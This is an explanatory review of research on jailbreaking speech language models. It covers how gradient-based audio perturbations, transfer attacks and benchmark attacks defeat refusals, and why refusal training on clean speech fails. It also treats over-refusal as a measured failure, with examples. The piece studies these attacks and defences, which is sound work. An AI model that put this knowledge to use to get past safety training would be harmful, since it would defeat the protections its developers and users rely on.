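# Helpfulness and safety under attack in speech language models

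## What speech language models are and how their helpfulness and safety are measured

A speech language model is a language model that takes speech as input through an audio encoder and answers, usually in text. Papers also call them audio LLMs or large audio language models. Their most basic use is spoken question answering, in which a person asks a question aloud and the model replies. Developers want the model to give useful answers to harmless questions and safe responses to harmful ones, such as how to launder money.

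A speech model can score well on both helpfulness and safety and still give harmful answers when someone tampers with the recording. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) built speech models, the best of which scored over 80% on both measures. They then got harmful answers about 90% of the time by adding barely perceptible changes to the audio. Whether being more helpful makes a model less safe therefore needs at least two answers, one for when harmful questions are asked normally and one for when the model is under attack.

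### From a spoken question to a written answer

Suppose someone asks aloud how composting works. The recording is a waveform, a sequence of numbers many times longer than the written sentence. The audio encoder, a network usually trained beforehand on a large amount of speech, turns the waveform into a series of vectors, each describing a short stretch of sound.

The encoder's output then passes to the adapter, which has two functions according to *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field. The adapter maps the encoder's vectors into the input space of the backbone, the text language model inside the system, which is built to take vectors that stand for pieces of words. It also shortens the sequence of vectors when the encoder's output is long, because a shorter input makes the backbone easier to train and run, and because it helps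 if speech arrives at roughly the rate of text. In the models of Peri and colleagues, the encoder cuts the length by a factor of four and the adapter's convolution layers halve it again, so the backbone receives one vector for every eight frames (short slices) of audio.

The backbone takes these vectors together with any written instruction, predicts the first text token of the answer, appends it to its input and repeats. Slightly simplified from the survey:

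next token = Backbone( Adapter( Encoder(speech) ), text so far )

The system does not have to transcribe what the person said at any point in this chain. Some models add a step that converts the sound into discrete audio tokens from a fixed list. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks on twelve audio models, sorts the open models it tests by whether they use continuous vectors or discrete tokens.

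In the older design, called a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the question and a text model answers the transcript. Arora and colleagues call it a strong baseline for many tasks, with known weaknesses. Recognition errors carry over into the answer, running several systems in series takes time, and the transcript drops tone of voice, which can reverse the meaning of a sarcastic remark. The cascade also has two safety advantages. Its text model receives only words, the kind of input developers have used longest in safety training, and altered audio can reach that model only by changing the transcript. In a speech language model, the alteration passes through the encoder and adapter, and could in principle give the backbone vectors that match no sentence. Peri and colleagues say that continuous signals like audio are also easier to attack than text, where an attacker has to search through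 discrete words.

Developers seldom train all the parts together. According to Arora and colleagues, they usually freeze the encoder (leave its weights unchanged), train the adapter from scratch, and sometimes fine-tune the backbone as well. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), another survey, calls training the whole model the optimal approach but notes that fully fine-tuning the backbone takes a lot of computing resources. The common compromise is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the backbone's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices whose product is added to them. This changes the backbone's output using far fewer resources than retraining it.

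Peri and colleagues trained about 27 million parameters around a 3-billion-parameter backbone and 66 million around a 7-billion-parameter one, under 1% in both cases. In *Granite-speech* (2025), the LoRA matrices attach only to the query and value projections in the backbone's attention layers. Freezing the backbone is common, but there are many exceptions. *Index-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech-recognition system in which the adapter was trained alone first, then the encoder and adapter were trained in full with LoRA on the backbone. In *Efficient Chain-of-Modality Reasoning via Progressive Compression for Spoken Language Models* (2026), the encoder stayed frozen and the entire 1.5-billion-parameter backbone was trainable. These choices matter for safety because a speech model often inherits what the backbone learned about refusing written requests. Peng and colleagues conclude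 that speech models inherit this only partially and do not automatically become robust to altered audio.

### Attacks, and four quantities to keep apart

Safety alignment is training meant to keep a model from helping with harmful requests. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer despite the alignment. In the attacks most relevant here, the attacker adds a perturbation, which is a small change to the audio signal. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients and use them to compute which changes to the audio make a harmful answer more likely. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they prepare the perturbation on another model and try it on the target.

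Four measurements then describe a model:

- **Helpfulness rate:** the share of harmless questions that get a useful answer.
- **Over-refusal rate:** the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.
- **Plain safety:** the share of harmful questions answered safely when nobody has altered the input.
- **Robustness:** how far safe behaviour survives when an attacker alters the input. Studies mostly report its opposite, the jailbreak success rate (JSR), which is the share of harmful questions that get a harmful answer.

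*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plain safety from robustness but uses other names for them. It calls the handling of harmful spoken requests "safety" and resilience to adversarial interference "security".

The helpfulness and safety measurements use different inputs, so one can change without the other. In an invented example, two models answer 100 harmless questions and 100 harmful ones. Model B is model A with additional training on harmless questions.

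| Quantity | Measured on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rate | 100 harmless questions | 55% | 80% |
| Over-refusal rate | the same 100 harmless questions | 5% | 5% |
| Plain safety | 100 harmful questions, unaltered | 90% | 90% |
| Jailbreak success rate | the 90 harmful questions answered safely before, now with altered audio | 72 of 90 (80%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |

B gives 25 more useful answers than A. All 25 replace wrong or irrelevant answers rather than refusals, so the over-refusal rate is the same. None of the 25 were answers to harmful questions.

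The last row depends on which questions are in the denominator. The table follows Peri and colleagues, who attack only the recordings that a model originally answered safely. Peng and colleagues start from all 246 harmful questions in their set, whether or not the model would have refused them. Their method would raise both invented models from 80% to 82%, assuming that the ten questions that already got harmful answers still get them. The two rates would differ much more for a model with a plain safety of 40%. Leaving out the failures also means that two models are rarely attacked on exactly the same questions. For several attacks, Peng and colleagues count an attack on a question as successful if any one of many variants works, which gives a higher rate than a single try would.

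Helpfulness and over-refusal are measured on the same inputs but capture different failures. When Peri and colleagues asked one of their models to recommend hidden beaches in South Florida, it over-refused, saying that as an AI language model it could not recommend any. SpeechGPT, a public speech model in the same tests, was asked about street food in Macau and recommended tacos in McAllen. Both answers count as unhelpful, but only the first involves caution. A low helpfulness rate alone is therefore poor evidence that safety training has made a model too cautious.

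### Why relevance belongs beside safety

Mishearing distorts the safety score more, because a model that mishears a harmful request can be scored as safe. When Peri and colleagues tested spoken questions about laundering money, one model gave advice on lending money. The answer was harmless and so counted as safe, but the model showed no sign of recognising a harmful request. They therefore also measure relevance, the share of questions where the answer addresses what was asked, and count an answer as a jailbreak only if it is both unsafe and relevant.

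In the invented example, models A and B each give 90 safe answers. If 15 of A's and only 2 of B's came from mishearing, the models still tie on safety alone, but A scores 75 and B scores 88 on answers that are both safe and relevant.

Peng and colleagues found that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, which both take audio as tokens, gave harmful answers far more often to written questions than to spoken ones. They attribute the gap to how poorly the two models handle audio. The audio results alone would have made these two look like the safer models.

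Aloufi and colleagues check comprehension first and score safety only on questions the model understood. This excludes misheard questions, whereas a combined safe-and-relevant score counts them as failures, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable. Under the rules of Peri and colleagues, a refusal is relevant, but changing the subject is irrelevant even when the model does it to avoid a harmful question, so deliberate evasion gets the same label as mishearing. It is hard to tell how often this matters, but refusal is clearly far from the only safe response. In the tests of Aloufi and colleagues, about 40% of the answers to understood harmful questions were harmless without being refusals.

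### What an LLM judge adds to the numbers

A language model, called an LLM judge, usually labels these answers instead of a person. It is given the question, the answer and labelling instructions, and it marks each answer as safe or unsafe, relevant or irrelevant, and helpful or unhelpful. Some judges grade on a scale, such as the 1 to 5 scale in Peng and colleagues, where a score of 4 or more counts as a successful jailbreak.

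Judges make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and the reported rate depends on both. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic for answers marked correct or incorrect, and it carries over directly to harmful and harmless. Let q₁ be the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. On average,

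reported rate = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀)

Lee and colleagues' illustrative judge misses 10% of the positives and raises a false alarm on 30% of the negatives, so q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. The invented models gave harmful answers to 10% of the unaltered harmful questions, which this judge would report as 36%. Under attack the true rate was 80%, which it would report as 78%. The judge overstates rates below 75% and understates rates above that. The attack's real effect of 70 points shrinks to 42, and any difference between two models also shrinks to 60% of its true size. If q₀ and q₁ are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a sample that humans have also labelled.

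All of this assumes that the judge errs equally often on ordinary and attacked answers, which is doubtful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from attacked text models and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. These findings are limited because humans labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right and the harmful answers that the first judge missed.

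Some judges overcount harmful answers and others undercount them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a classifier built for the task flagged too many answers as harmful while general LLM judges missed too many harmful ones, so the same answers produced different attack success rates. It also warns of judges that react to a refusal sentence and ignore what follows. Peri and colleagues show such answers from jailbroken speech models, which open with a refusal and then give the harmful content.

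Three of the speech studies checked their judges against human labels. Peng and colleagues checked 180 labels by hand and found 1.7% false positives. Aloufi and colleagues report 85.33% agreement with humans on a subset. Peri and colleagues hand-labelled 100 answers and kept the judge instructions that matched them best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 80%. That score is probably a little too high, because they chose the instructions using the same 100 answers. Errors of this size could hardly produce a jump from 10% to 80%, but they could easily create or hide a five-point difference between two training methods.

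### Two claims that go by the name of trade-off

One claim is that making a model more helpful causes it to become less safe. Testing this requires training the same model with and without some ingredient, and measuring plain safety and robustness both times. Comparing finished models from different developers can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in backbone, data and safety training.

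The other claim is that a model's helpfulness score gives no information about its robustness. This can be true even if increasing helpfulness doesn't reduce safety. The invented models fit this claim well and count against the causal one, because B gained 25 points of helpfulness without losing any safety. But a single pair can only show that one score can change without the other. Showing that one gives no information about the other would require attacking many models in the same way.

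Some of the apparent causal trade-off between helpfulness and safety comes from the scoring. Refusing a harmless question normally counts as unhelpful, so refusal training that also makes a model refuse harmless questions raises plain safety and lowers helpfulness. Better hearing can also move the two scores in opposite directions, even if the model's willingness to refuse doesn't change. If model A learned to understand the 15 harmful questions it had misheard, and then answered them harmfully, its helpfulness would probably rise while its plain safety fell from 90% to 75%, and its score for safe and relevant answers would stay at 75%.

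## Safety on ordinary questions and under attack in the SpeechGuard experiment

The question of whether helpfulness and safety conflict in speech models goes back to *SpeechGuard*, an experiment by Peri and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. They posted the paper as a preprint in May 2024 and published it that August in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. As far as they knew, it was the first study of jailbreaks of combined speech and language models. They set out to examine the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and when their most helpful model refused a harmless question, they saw a "healthy tension" between the two. The attack results are less consistent with such a trade-off, because models with very different scores on ordinary questions all lost nearly all of their refusals under the same attack.

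### The models and the questions

The team attacked four speech models. They share an audio encoder and most of a training recipe, and differ in the backbone and in two training steps:

- **Flan-basic** uses the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL as its backbone and skipped speech-recognition pre-training.
- **Flan** has the same backbone and did go through that pre-training, on 2,500 hours of transcribed speech.
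- **Mistral** uses the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the same pre-training.
- **Mistral-FT** matches Mistral, except that the team first fine-tuned the backbone on written safety data.

Neither backbone had explicit safety training. When Peri and colleagues gave the harmful questions to the original models as text, Flan-T5-XL answered 2.2% of them safely and Mistral 3.9%. The refusals therefore come almost entirely from what the team added. The main addition was a mix of general instruction data and refusal data, consisting of 160,000 spoken questions with written answers (about 150 hours of synthetic speech). The team also trained variants that left out some of these additions, but reports attacks on only one of them, Flan-basic.

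The team started with 390 written harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading language models both refused. This filter removes borderline requests, so the plain safety scores describe only clear-cut cases. Fifteen American English speakers read the questions aloud, and the set includes each reading at two audio sampling rates. The resulting 360 recordings contain only 180 separate questions, which matters for the statistics below.

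The 100 harmless questions cover tasks such as coding, logic, mathematics and rewriting text. The same in-house text-to-speech system produced the audio for these questions and the training speech. The helpfulness test therefore used the kind of voice the models were trained on, while the safety test used human voices. Claude 2.1, a text model from Anthropic, labelled the answers in both tests.

### Scores before and during the attack

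All figures are percentages. The first three columns show results on unaltered speech, and the last three show the jailbreak success rate on recordings that the model had originally answered safely and relevantly.

| Model | Helpfulness | Plain safety | Safe and relevant | White-box attack | Random noise, 30 dB | Random noise, 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-basic | 26 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
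| Flan | 42 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 95.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Mistral | 79 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-FT | 81 | 84.2 | 83.9 | 97.0 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

Random noise served as a control, to test whether any disturbance of the audio would make a model answer harmfully or only one that an attacker had computed. The decibel figures compare the energy of the speech with the energy of the added sound, so a higher number means a quieter addition. At 30 dB the noise carries a thousandth of the energy of the speech, and at 60 dB a millionth. The attack's perturbations averaged between 62 and 68 dB, quieter than either noise level, yet they produced harmful answers for more than nine recordings in ten. Noise did so for fewer than 8% of the recordings on every model, even though each recording got three tries and a single harmful answer counted.

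The percentages have different denominators, so counts of recordings are easier to compare. Mistral-FT, the most helpful model, answered 302 of the 360 harmful recordings (83.9%) safely and relevantly. The attack broke 293 of those 302 (97.0%), leaving safe responses to 9 recordings, or 2.5% of all 360. The paper states the 302 directly. The other starting counts are calculated from the percentages, and they also reproduce the reported noise rates.

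| Model | Safe and relevant before the attack | Broken | Held | Held, as a share of all 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-basic | 351 | 328 | 23 | 6.4% |
| Flan | 351 | 334 | 17 | 4.7% |
| Mistral | 292 | 282 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Mistral-FT | 302 | 293 | 9 | 2.5% |

Mistral-FT did well on the measures that a developer would normally check before release, so poor initial alignment does not explain the collapse. On written versions of the same harmful questions, Llama-2-13B, a text model trained for safety, gave safe and relevant answers 73.9% of the time, ten points below Mistral-FT on speech. SpeechGPT's rate was 43.9%, and its helpfulness rate was 63%.

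### Are the more helpful models weaker?

From the top of the results table to the bottom, helpfulness rises from 26% to 81%, the white-box success rate rises with it at every step, and the number of recordings that withstand the attack falls from 23 to 9. One could take this as evidence that greater helpfulness reduces robustness.

The matching order is thin evidence for that. The four models form two pairs, each with a shared backbone, so the matching order amounts to three agreements. The Mistral pair scores higher than the Flan pair on both measures, and the order within each pair is the same on both. If each agreement were a coin flip, all three would occur one time in eight. One of the three is also weak, because the two Mistral models differ by only 2 points on a helpfulness test of 100 questions. A score of 81 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 87%, and a score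 of 79 with a similarly wide range, so a different set of questions could easily have reversed their order.

The success rates are all close to the maximum, and they differ by 3.6 points between the least and the most helpful model. That is a little over two standard errors if all recordings are treated as independent, which many researchers would call significant. But each question appears twice, and a model probably tends to succeed on both recordings of a question or fail on both. If the 360 recordings carry only as much information as 180 questions, the difference drops to about one and a half standard errors. The gaps within each pair of models are smaller, at 1.8 points for Flan and 0.4 for Mistral.

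Even if the difference is real, the backbones could explain it. Flan-T5-XL and Mistral differ in size, architecture and original training data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of helpfulness. The scoring also favours the observed order, because irrelevant answers don't count as jailbreaks. A model that fails three quarters of harmless questions may sometimes fail to produce a relevant harmful answer too, which would be counted as robustness.

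Plain safety doesn't change in step with helpfulness either. The two Flan models score around 98% and the two Mistral models in the low eighties, so most of the drop is between the two backbones. Mistral-FT scores higher than Mistral on both measures, though chance could explain the margins. A fifth speech model, a Mistral without speech-recognition pre-training, scored 55% on helpfulness and only 63.1% on plain safety, well below the other two Mistral models on both. It could have helped the comparison, but the paper reports no attack on it.

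So the white-box rates are good evidence that neither helpfulness nor safety on ordinary questions protected any of these models from an attacker with full access. They give no good reason to think that helpful models are easier to break than unhelpful ones.

### What effort, noise and transfer reveal

The Mistral-based models gave way to the white-box attack sooner than the Flan-based models, a difference that success rates near 100% barely show. The attack adjusts the audio in repeated rounds. For the Mistral-based models, 80% of the successful attacks took fewer than 20 rounds, while attacks on the Flan-based models took up to 40. The final perturbations were also quieter for the Mistral models. They averaged 68 dB below the speech, against 62 dB for Flan-basic, which means they had a quarter of the energy. This second difference largely follows from the first, because an attack that stops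 after fewer rounds has had less time to build up a loud perturbation.

The rates under the noise control are further from any ceiling, and they fit better with the idea that more helpful models are more vulnerable. At 30 dB the rates rise steadily with helpfulness, from 0.6% for the least helpful model to 7.3% for the most helpful, and the gap between Flan-basic and Mistral-FT is too large to be explained by chance. At 60 dB the order nearly holds. This may be partly because a model with a safety rate of 84% before any noise is added has more harmful questions that it only just refuses, so slight noise or a repeated try is enough to make it answer. However, the large differences again coincide with the change of backbone.

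For the transfer attacks, Peri and colleagues tested each model on recordings they had altered to attack a different model. The table gives the jailbreak success rates as a percentage of the recordings that the target model had originally handled safely.

| Target | Prepared on Flan-basic | Prepared on Flan | Prepared on Mistral | Prepared on Mistral-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-basic | – | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
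| Flan | 6.0 | – | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 17.8 | 14.2 | – | 19.5 |
| Mistral-FT | 11.6 | 6.6 | 11.9 | – |

These rates vary far more than the white-box ones. Transfer attacks succeeded on at most 6.0% of recordings against either Flan model and at least 6.6% against either Mistral model. Vulnerability no longer follows helpfulness among the most helpful models, because Mistral-FT was less vulnerable than Mistral to perturbations from both Flan models. The extra safety training on text is the most natural explanation, although the comparison involves only one pair of models. The attack prepared on Flan succeeded on 6.6% of recordings against Mistral-FT, no better than random noise.

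Loudness could explain some of the contrast between backbones, since the perturbations transferred from Flan models to Mistral models were louder than those transferred the other way. But it can't explain all of it. Loud perturbations passed between the two Flan models broke at most 6.0% of recordings, while quiet ones prepared on Mistral-FT broke 19.5% of Mistral's recordings.

The transfer rates are also higher than an attacker could expect in a realistic case, because all four models have the same encoder and much the same training data. The team calls this a grey-box setting. When it tried perturbations from the two Flan models on SpeechGPT, they jailbroke the model on 6.3% and 10.4% of the 158 recordings it had originally answered safely. Random noise succeeded on 20.3% and 22.2%. Some of that difference may arise because the team made three tries with noise and apparently only one with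 each transferred perturbation, but the result provides no evidence that the perturbations transfer to a model from another developer.

Perturbations also transferred poorly from one question to another on the same model. The team tested each recording with ten perturbations from successful attacks on other recordings and counted a success if any of the ten worked. The success rates ranged from 5.1% to 8.2%, not far above noise. The white-box attacks, which succeeded nearly every time, used perturbations fitted to one recording on one model.

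In practice, safety therefore depends much more on an attacker's access to the model than on the differences among these models. Mistral-FT refused most clear-cut harmful questions. Perturbations made with related models overcame up to 12% of those refusals, while an attacker who could read Mistral-FT's own gradients overcame 97%. Anyone can read a model's gradients if its developer publishes the weights.

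### Why refusals learned on clean speech fail on altered audio

Refusal training shows a model harmful questions and adjusts its weights until it refuses them. In ordinary refusal training every one of those recordings is clean. Writing x for a recording, f for the model and L for the penalty when its answer departs from a refusal, this training minimises

average over recordings of L( f(x), refusal )

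To withstand an attack, the model would also need a low penalty for the worst small change δ to each recording:

average over recordings of [ largest L( f(x + δ), refusal ) over all small δ ]

The first quantity can be close to zero while the second is large. A five-second recording at 16 kHz consists of 80,000 numbers, and small changes to them can produce a vast number of variants that sound the same to a person. Clean training speech contains almost none of these variants, so training on it doesn't directly teach the model how to respond to them.

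An attacker who targets text input can only swap whole words or pieces of words, but one who targets audio can change each of the 80,000 numbers in the input by any amount. The encoder, adapter and backbone are also differentiable from end to end, so a white-box attacker can compute how changing each number affects the answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this is worth. Let G(x) be the model's lean towards refusal, positive when it is about to refuse and negative when it is about to comply. For a small change,

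G(x + δ) ≈ G(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the sensitivity of G to the i-th number in the recording. With random noise, about half of the terms push towards refusal and half push away from it, so they mostly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of n. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can make every term push the same way, and the sum then grows with n itself. For n = 80,000 the ratio is about 280. Real sensitivities are uneven and the approximation fails for larger changes, so the true advantage will be smaller. But it accounts for the most striking contrast in the experiment, where computed changes broke over 93% of the recordings and louder random ones broke between 0.3% and 7.3%.

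Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, directly measured a version of G, the difference between the weight a model gives to openers such as "I'm" or "Sorry" and the weight it gives to openers such as "Sure" or "Here". To find where in the model this difference arises, they used the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates refused requests from answered ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, G averaged 6.85 on harmful spoken requests. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 of the backbone's 28 lowered it to −0.25, while removing the matching direction where the audio enters the backbone changed it by only 0.013. A direction fitted on written prompts had 99% of the effect of the one fitted on speech.

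The four other audio models in the study showed the same broad pattern, with the largest effects in the middle and later layers of the backbone. This suggests that a spoken refusal depends heavily on something the backbone had already learned from text. If so, a perturbation only has to shift the backbone's internal state away from the region that leads to refusal, and the words a person hears can stay the same. This last point is an inference, because Foo and Lee didn't test altered audio.

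Their results are also a reason not to treat refusal as a single switch. The effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 when they replaced their templated harmless prompts with more natural ones, so some of it came from the original phrasing. In addition, similar falls in G turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's.

A more direct test of the explanation is to train on altered recordings and check whether the model gives more safe answers under attack. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Amazon, did this, again with Flan-T5-XL as a backbone. A model that learned refusals on clean speech went from 97.0% safe answers without an attack to 48.5% under the strongest attack compared. A model that learned them on altered speech went from 100%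 to 71.2%. On the 66 test questions, that is 32 safe answers under attack for the first model and 47 for the second. The lack of altered recordings in the training data is evidently part of the problem. Adding some still left the model giving unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the questions under attack, which is unsurprising given how many ways a recording can be altered.

### How firm the success rates are

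The follow-up also shows that attacks do not always succeed as often as they did in *SpeechGuard*. A safety-trained model stayed safe on about 5% of harmful recordings in *SpeechGuard*, while one with the same backbone stayed safe on 48.5% in the follow-up. The studies differ in training data, test questions and the length of the attack, and Alexos and colleagues count irrelevant answers as safe. Their LLM judge also flagged only 65% of the answers that humans called unsafe, so the true share of safe answers was probably below 48.5%.

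In *SpeechGuard*, the judge had an unusual influence on the attack figures because the team ended each attack at the first answer judged unsafe and relevant. An attack continued if the judge missed a harmful answer, but a false alarm ended it and counted as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, in text models, such false alarms disproportionately inflate the success rates of attacks that sample many answers. Safety without an attack was measured from one answer per recording, so a missed harmful answer there makes the model look safer than it is. Together, the two kinds of error could exaggerate how much an attack changes the model's behaviour.

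The noise control gives a rough limit on how much judge errors over repeated tries could inflate the attack's success rate on Mistral-FT. Three tries with the louder noise produced a flagged answer for 7.3% of its recordings, counting both real failures and false alarms. If every try had the same independent chance, twenty tries would flag about 40%. Going by the figures for the Mistral models, the attack broke roughly 78% within twenty rounds, with far quieter perturbations. Judge errors could therefore explain a few points of difference between models much more easily than the attack's overall success.

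Two sets of attack success rates in the paper also disagree. One comes from the main white-box results, and the other is the no-defence baseline for its tests of added noise as a countermeasure. They should match if they describe the same attacks on the same recordings.

| Model | Main white-box results | Baseline in the defence test |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-basic | 93.4% | 90.3% |
| Flan | 95.2% | 90.9% |
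| Mistral | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| Mistral-FT | 97.0% | 93.9% |

For Mistral-FT, no whole number of recordings out of 302 gives 93.9%, so the baseline must come from a different set. The figures fit a test on half of the recordings, perhaps those at one sampling rate. Counts of 159 out of 176, 160 out of 176, 136 out of 145 and 138 out of 147 reproduce all four rates exactly. This explanation is inferred from the percentages, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two sets.

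In both sets of results, the attack succeeded on at least 90% of the recordings for every model. But each model's rate differs by 2.8 to 4.3 points between the two sets, about as much as the 3.6-point gap between the least and most helpful models in the main results. The rates follow the same order by helpfulness in both sets, which would be stronger evidence if the second set were clearly an independent run. Outside researchers can't check this by repeating the experiment on the same models, because the team withheld the models and training data over concerns about misuse.

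## Whether more capable speech models are safer: comparisons across models

The four models in *SpeechGuard* came from one team and shared most of their training, so comparisons across many developers' models provide broader evidence. In these comparisons, models that do better on spoken tasks also tend to be safer when people ask harmful questions without using an attack. Under attack, the link is much weaker, and whether it is positive or negative depends on the kind of attack.

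### Task scores and refusals in VoiceBench

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured helpfulness and refusal on the same models, using eight sets of spoken instructions. Seven sets test helpfulness in a broad sense, through open questions, general knowledge, multiple-choice exams, reasoning and instructions about the format of an answer. The eighth consists of 520 harmful requests. The benchmark's overall score averages all eight, so a model can raise it just by refusing more harmful requests. The table below reports helpfulness and refusal separately. Its task score averages the seven helpfulness sets, using the published results for spoken input.

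| Model | Task score (out of 100) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade: Whisper and GPT-4o | 85.6 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 84.4 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini-Audio | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| Cascade: Whisper and Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 98.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.3 | 96.7 |
| DiVA | 49.1 | 98.3 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 42.9 | 11.4 |
| VITA | 37.7 | 26.7 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 29.7 | 57.5 |
| Mini-Omni | 29.2 | 37.1 |
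| Moshi | 27.9 | 44.2 |

Excluding the two cascades, the rank correlation between task score and refusal is 0.69, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one reverses the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. The models at the top can't have got there by refusing everything, because refusing harmless questions would lower their task scores.

Refusal rates do not rise steadily with capability, though. Four of the nine speech models refuse over 96% of harmful requests, and the other five refuse under 58%. Among those five, the ranking by refusal rate is nearly the reverse of the ranking by task performance, with LLaMA-Omni doing best on the tasks and refusing least.

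The scoring probably exaggerates the link as well. Chen and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains one of a list of set phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". If a model mishears a harmful request and talks about something else, its answer contains none of these phrases and counts as unsafe. Models that often mishear speech therefore score lower on both helpfulness and safety.

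### Twelve models with and without an attack

*JALMBench* has the opposite bias, because its judge normally counts a harmless answer to a misheard request as safe. If more capable models still score as safer on this benchmark, mishearing is unlikely to explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, against eight attacks. Four are written attacks that come from research on text models and that a synthetic voice reads aloud. The other four target audio models, and most edit the sound, reword the spoken request or split the request between speech and text. In the main results, the attacker never needs the target model's weights.

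Only five speech models appear in both papers, which is too few for a useful correlation. But Peng and colleagues also tested all twelve of their models on OpenBookQA, a VoiceBench task with 455 spoken multiple-choice questions on common knowledge. Its accuracy score is a narrow measure of helpfulness, but it is available for every model. In the table, rank 1 means the highest accuracy or the lowest jailbreak success rate (JSR). Every JSR is a share of the same 246 harmful questions. The last two columns use the average over the eight attacks, excluding the unattacked questions.

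| Model | OpenBookQA accuracy (%) | Rank | JSR, no attack (%) | Rank | Mean JSR, eight attacks (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 88.6 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 39.2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.0 | 2 | 5.7 | 2 | 68.8 | 10 |
| VITA-1.5 | 71.2 | 3 | 14.6 | 6 | 62.9 | 7 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 52.5 | 4 | 19.5 | 7 | 59.5 | 6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 44.2 | 5 | 7.3 | 3 | 54.6 | 4 |
| DiVA | 36.0 | 6 | 7.7 | 4 | 38.1 | 1 |
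| Freeze-Omni | 30.8 | 7 | 13.0 | 5 | 65.4 | 9 |
| VITA-1.0 | 29.9 | 8 | 41.5 | 11 | 69.7 | 11 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 27.3 | 9 | 58.9 | 12 | 71.7 | 12 |
| Spirit LM | 9.7 | 10 | 27.2 | 9 | 56.3 | 5 |
| SpeechGPT | 3.3 | 11 | 20.7 | 8 | 42.9 | 3 |
| SALMONN | 2.6 | 12 | 38.6 | 10 | 63.9 | 8 |

To get the rank correlation, take the difference d between a model's two ranks and square it. VITA-1.5, for example, is third on accuracy and sixth on safety without an attack, so d is −3 and its square is 9. Adding the squares over all n models gives Σd², and

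rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squares add up to 62 without an attack and 238 under attack. With n = 12, this gives

no attack: 1 − (6 × 62) / (12 × 143) = 0.78

under attack: 1 − (6 × 238) / (12 × 143) = 0.17

If the two rankings were unrelated, twelve independent models would produce a correlation outside the range of about −0.59 to 0.59 only one time in twenty. The correlation without an attack is outside this range, but the correlation under attack is well inside it.

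The result without an attack is also fairly stable, staying between 0.72 and 0.80 when any single model is left out. Removing both commercial models lowers it to 0.62, so they account for part of the link but not most of it. Peng and colleagues report two figures for GLM-4-Voice without an attack, 19.5% and 26.4%, and with the higher one the result is 0.73. The choice of voice matters little, since harmful answers averaged 21.5% across the twelve models with human speakers and 22.1% in the matching test with a synthetic voice.

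A single model can change the correlation under attack considerably. It rises to 0.32 without SpeechGPT, a weak model with few harmful answers, and falls to −0.04 without GPT-4o-Audio. Chen and colleagues measured DiVA's accuracy on OpenBookQA at 25.5%, ten points below the figure in the table, and using their figure would by itself move the correlation to −0.03. With twelve models, the uncertainty runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so the data can't rule out a substantial positive or negative correlation.

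### How mishearing disturbs the ranking

OpenBookQA offers four options, so guessing should score about 25%. SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and SALMONN scored under 10%, so they often failed to choose an option. Cui, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *VoxEval*, found something similar with a spoken version of MMLU, an exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. SpeechGPT got at most 0.02% right across a range of voices and recording conditions. Spirit LM got around 20% and GLM-4-Voice around 37%.

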